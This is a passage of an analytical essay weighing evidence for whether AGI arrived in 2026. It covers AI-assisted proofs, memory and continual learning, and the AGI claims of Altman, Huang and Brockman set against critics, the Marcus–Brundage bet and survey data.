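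The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a long-standing bound on how many of the zeros lie where it predicts. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including two proofs of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through one such proof. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), a mathematician called its implications "staggering".

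On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to Williams. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

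These results refute the claim that models only recombine their data, if that means they can only repeat or lightly adapt answers they have seen, because no such answers existed. A weaker version of the claim is that models can only combine existing ideas in new ways. The Riemann proof might fit that description, since the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". But then "only" is misleading. Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and a new connection is a recombination. The proof is so long that mathematicians can't yet tell how many new ideas it contains.

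It's also hard to say how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts to get closer to a proof, though he felt the model left him behind near the end. Almost all of OpenAI's October 6 results came from a simple prompt, so they are better evidence of what a model can discover alone. The Riemann proof is better evidence of how hard a problem a model can solve with an expert.

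In 2023 Bubeck suggested a higher standard, a theorem that no human could prove. The Riemann hypothesis may not meet it, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of ability in other fields. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. With a proof checker, a model can quickly find out whether an argument works and try again thousands of times. A wedding plan isn't fully tested until the wedding, and even then the guests may disagree about whether it worked. The proofs show that training on existing text doesn't confine a model to existing knowledge, but they don't show whether the same ability carries over to work without a checker, where the models' record is mixed.

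### Learning after deployment

An engineer who is bad at serving code in January may be good at it by June. A standard language model doesn't improve this way, because its weights stay fixed after release. Even a model that worked as well as anyone could on a first day would lack an experienced employee's memory of old conversations, familiarity with the code and knowledge of things nobody wrote down. This is one reason METR compares an eight-hour horizon with what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours.

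This is what the zeros that GPT-4 and GPT-5 got for storing memories mean in practice. In OpenAI's figures, the success rate on shorter tasks doubled between March and October, but the company released new models in that time. Much of the gain may have come from retraining rather than from anything the agents learned on the job.

Defenders reply that a model can learn without changing its weights if its software gives it a place to store what it learns. A long context lets it refer back to earlier work, and a memory tool lets it write notes in files and read them in a later session. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 stayed focused on tasks millions of tokens long and used its own notes to improve its results. The company also had it play the card game *Slay the Spire* with files that lasted between sessions. The files improved its performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's,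 and Fable 5 reached the game's final act three times as often.

The comparison suggests that using notes well is a skill, and that newer models are better at it. A model with good notes can remember a client's preferences or a strategy that failed last time, which answers the simplest form of the objection, that a deployed model forgets everything by the next day. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A beginner at the piano who takes detailed notes on every lesson still needs to practise, and a model that has to reread its instructions before each task may never become as fluent as one whose weights have changed. Notes also take up limited space in the context, so someone has to decide what to drop.

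Continual learning would update a model's weights during use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages older skills because the same weights support both. In a mild case, SIMA 2 scored lower in science and mathematics after it learned to play video games.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues tried to reduce how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. They used a network with many separate memory slots and, for each new fact, changed only the slots that the fact activated unusually strongly. The network learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far less of what it already knew. However, they tested the method on question answering, and remembering a new fact is much easier than developing the judgement of an experienced colleague.

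The Remote Labor Index can't measure that kind of improvement, because each project is a separate job. A better test would keep one agent in the same job for six months, without a new model from the developer, and compare its work in the last month with its work in the first. A new employee could do the same job for comparison.

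## Declarations by company leaders and surveys of researchers

Company leaders can use models before release and see results that their companies never publish, so their opinions could be useful evidence about AGI. But a claim that AGI has arrived is not very informative unless readers know what the speaker means by it. When de Freitas declared the game over in 2022, he at least listed the problems that remained, while most of the leaders who declared AGI in 2026 were vaguer.

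### From o3 to a billion-dollar company

In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog Marginal Revolution that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was AGI. He invited doubters to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Like Sloan's imaginary demonstration for the GPT-3 team, this compares a model with people's expectations, which may have been too low. Cowen also doubted that the concept was well defined. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) links to an older Marginal Revolution post about Claude 3 Opus. The post said the model's intelligence wasn't general because it probably couldn't dribble a basketball intelligently, though many people couldn't either.

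In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it." At about the same time, he told Bloomberg that AGI had become a very sloppy term (Kahn, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026). In a Forbes profile from February 2026, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still take a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs (Techyes, *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*, 2026). Later that month he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*, 2026). In another interview, quoted by Windows Central, he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to superintelligence.

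These statements are hard to use as evidence because Altman didn't say which standard he was applying in each. His concession that breakthroughs were still needed is the most informative, since it implies that he thought the models of early 2026 lacked something, though he didn't say what.

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion within the next five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. Later, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

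Fridman's definition is too narrow and too easy to meet by luck. An agent could build a hugely popular app and still be unable to do most other work, and most people are generally intelligent but will never found a billion-dollar company. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang defines intelligence as a loop of perception, understanding, reasoning and planning, and distinguishes it from humanity, which includes compassion and determination. His definition leaves out learning, the ability Voss and Goertzel cared about most.

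By the summer he seemed to have lost interest in the milestone. According to TechSpot, he called it senseless on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI limited to certain tasks is very close to what the field has always called narrow AI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained his view at more length before Astra's launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but the idea had turned out to be "this blurry thing". He thought the world was now in the AGI era, and that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

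Brockman's criterion was that a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself, and said that notes had worked amazingly well. This is closer to the original idea of AGI than Huang's criterion of a billion-dollar company. But it doesn't specify how much a system must learn, how quickly, or how long it must retain what it learns, so a chatbot that saves a user's favourite restaurants in a file already meets it in a minimal sense.

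Over the year, OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions to show their models the right way to do various jobs. Brockman also said in the interview that a number of these now made Astra's work worse, because it could find better methods by itself. He gave no figures, but outsiders could not have made this observation, and OpenAI could publish a comparison of Astra's work with and without the instructions. The observation is better evidence of generality than his opinion about the AGI label.

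At a press briefing for the launch on September 3, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he declined to make it official and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a report that Siegler quotes.

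He particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer. Earlier models usually needed a special connection to each program, whereas Astra can use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. This adds breadth by greatly increasing the number of tasks Astra can attempt, but it doesn't show how well Astra learns to use a program it has never seen.

Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and promised 400,000 more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that Nvidia sells for training and running AI. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The article presents the two men as judging the model differently. They may well have, but their statements are compatible, because someone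 who believed that AGI had arrived would have more reason to be careful.

### The AGI Society's evaluation

On September 10 the AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, compared these claims with the public evidence about Astra. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. That is true of Huang's post but slightly unfair to Brockman, who had given a rough criterion, though no way to tell whether Astra met it.

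The society then listed tests researchers had proposed over more than 70 years. They include Turing's imitation game; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do people's jobs. Nobody had run many of these tests on Astra. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain.

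Astra can't be said to have failed tests that nobody has run, and some of them need a robot, which would exclude a language model however intelligent it was. The missing results still matter to a claim of generality, because strong results on a dozen tests of reasoning and computer work don't show how well Astra would do on tests of very different abilities.

The society's third point concerns a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI disclosed within days of the two declarations. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof therefore shows what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only the second step is evidence of what Astra can do. If one model got credit for another's work, a company could assemble an "AGI" from one model that proves theorems, another that drives cars and a third that writes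 novels, even if none of them could do the others' work. The result does support Brockman's looser claim about an era, which doesn't depend on one model.

### Sceptics and a ten-task bet

Marcus answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and described the post as "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat," according to Forrester. He had been more positive about Astra itself on launch day, calling it impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. Such selective access could easily bias first impressions, but it can't explain the scores ARC Prize measured.

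In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was sure there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few odd failures would rule out AGI only if AGI had to match people at everything, and Goertzel and Wang never set that standard.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The company's charter refers to "economically valuable work", and she pointed out that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Caring for a relative, for example, may take a lot of intelligence and earn nothing. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and using which tools. She concluded that Astra hasn't achieved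 AGI because the concept is too unstable to measure, but that premise supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can tell whether Astra has achieved it.

Altman had recently gone further, calling AGI poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. The term has become useful for marketing, but researchers used it to describe a scientific goal long before OpenAI existed. His remark also makes it harder to treat OpenAI's announcement as a scientific finding.

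Marcus had already committed himself to something more definite. On December 30, 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They grouped the tasks by difficulty, apparently as follows:

| Level | Tasks |
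|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
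| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Other motives aside, Brundage should accept these terms only if he thinks his chance of winning, p, is above 10/11, or about 91 percent, because only then is 2,000p greater than 20,000(1 − p). The terms are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, since he could accept them while thinking he would probably lose.

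The rules also cover the problem the AGI Society raised about Navier–Stokes. They don't allow ten completely separate systems to split the tasks, but they do allow some tailoring. The judges may count a task as feasible if it would take roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Three of the ten do call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so a system that did everything else perfectly would score seven and lose, as would almost every human. Success would therefore be very good evidence of generality, but a score of seven in 2027 would be weak evidence that a system lacks it.

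On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. The most progress has been in mathematics. Converting the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of work the last task describes, but the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas. The Riemann proof was a historic discovery, but Alpöge's large part in it may conflict with the requirement of "little or no human involvement".

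### Stricter standards at Google DeepMind

DeepMind co-founders Legg and Demis Hassabis still placed AGI in the future in late 2026. Both use stricter definitions than Brockman or Huang. Legg's minimum is a system that can do the range of mental tasks people can usually do. Kahn asks which tasks and which people this means. Under the March 2026 framework from Burnell, Legg and their DeepMind colleagues, a system should at least match the median person on all ten cognitive faculties, compared with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

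That standard is much lower than the bet's because the median adult doesn't write prize-winning novels, but it's higher in that a system can't make up for a weak faculty with a strong one. The framework describes current models as "jagged": better than most people at mathematics and recalling facts, but far behind average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. Existing tests were weakest for five of the faculties, so the team announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for better tests.

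Brockman and the DeepMind team both consider learning essential. Brockman is satisfied if a system adapts usefully by taking notes, while the DeepMind team wants its learning and memory to match a typical adult's.

### Interests and the Microsoft clause

Most of these speakers have something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that Astra runs on, and Huang announced the next 400,000 chips in the same post in which he declared AGI. TechSpot notes that he had also stressed the need for more computing power on the August earnings call. If he hoped to excite investors in September, he doesn't seem to have succeeded. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that investors didn't care.

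OpenAI once had a contractual interest in declaring AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when that had happened. Declaring AGI could therefore have freed OpenAI's best models from the agreement, to Microsoft's disadvantage.

The technology publication The Information later reported that the companies' 2023 contract defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was nowhere near that. Kahn puts its reported 2025 revenue at $13 billion, and it was still losing money. A profit target is easier to check than intelligence but doesn't measure it. A narrow program for placing advertisements could meet the target, and a brilliant general system would miss it if its owner gave it away.

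In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They later revised the agreement again, and by the time Astra launched, Brockman could tell reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The clause therefore can't explain why he welcomed the AGI era in September 2026, though its removal may have made him freer to do so because such a statement no longer had legal consequences.

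Some people and companies have an interest in denying that AGI has arrived. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to Altman's claim in February that he didn't think "we are anywhere close to AGI," according to *Latest Analysis*, a summary of the Forbes profile. For years, Microsoft had been the party to the contract that benefited if AGI was far off. Marcus has a reputation as a critic of language models and a bet to win. Sloan observed that AI companies can also profit from keeping AGI just out of reach.

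Having an interest in declaring AGI doesn't make someone wrong, but it does reduce how much their declaration adds to evidence that people can check for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip seller would declare AGI 90 percent of the time if it had arrived and 60 percent of the time if it hadn't. The seller's declaration would be weak evidence for AGI, multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If a researcher with nothing to gain would declare AGI 60 percent of the time if it had arrived and 5 percent of the time if it hadn't, the researcher's declaration would multiply the odds by 12.

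### What researchers said about scaling

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of those who gave an opinion on AGI, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

This was strong disagreement with the view de Freitas had expressed about Gato. But the question was about a method, and people often cite the answer as if it were about a date or a particular model. A respondent could have expected a new approach to produce AGI within two years and still have answered "very unlikely". It's also unclear what counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025. Astra fits the description in that it used far more computing power than its predecessors, but developers have also changed how they train models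 to reason and use tools, so both sides could claim that Astra proved them right.

Asking researchers whether AGI is already here would create a different problem, because their answers would depend on how they define it. For example, if 100 researchers all agreed that a model has very broad skills but learns poorly on the job, and 40 of them defined AGI by breadth and 60 by learning, 40 percent would say that AGI has arrived. If ten of the 60 then switched to defining it by breadth, the figure would rise to 50 percent, even though the model and everyone's view of its abilities had stayed the same. A more useful survey would ask separately about breadth, learning and reliability, and describe the level of performance that each answer requires.
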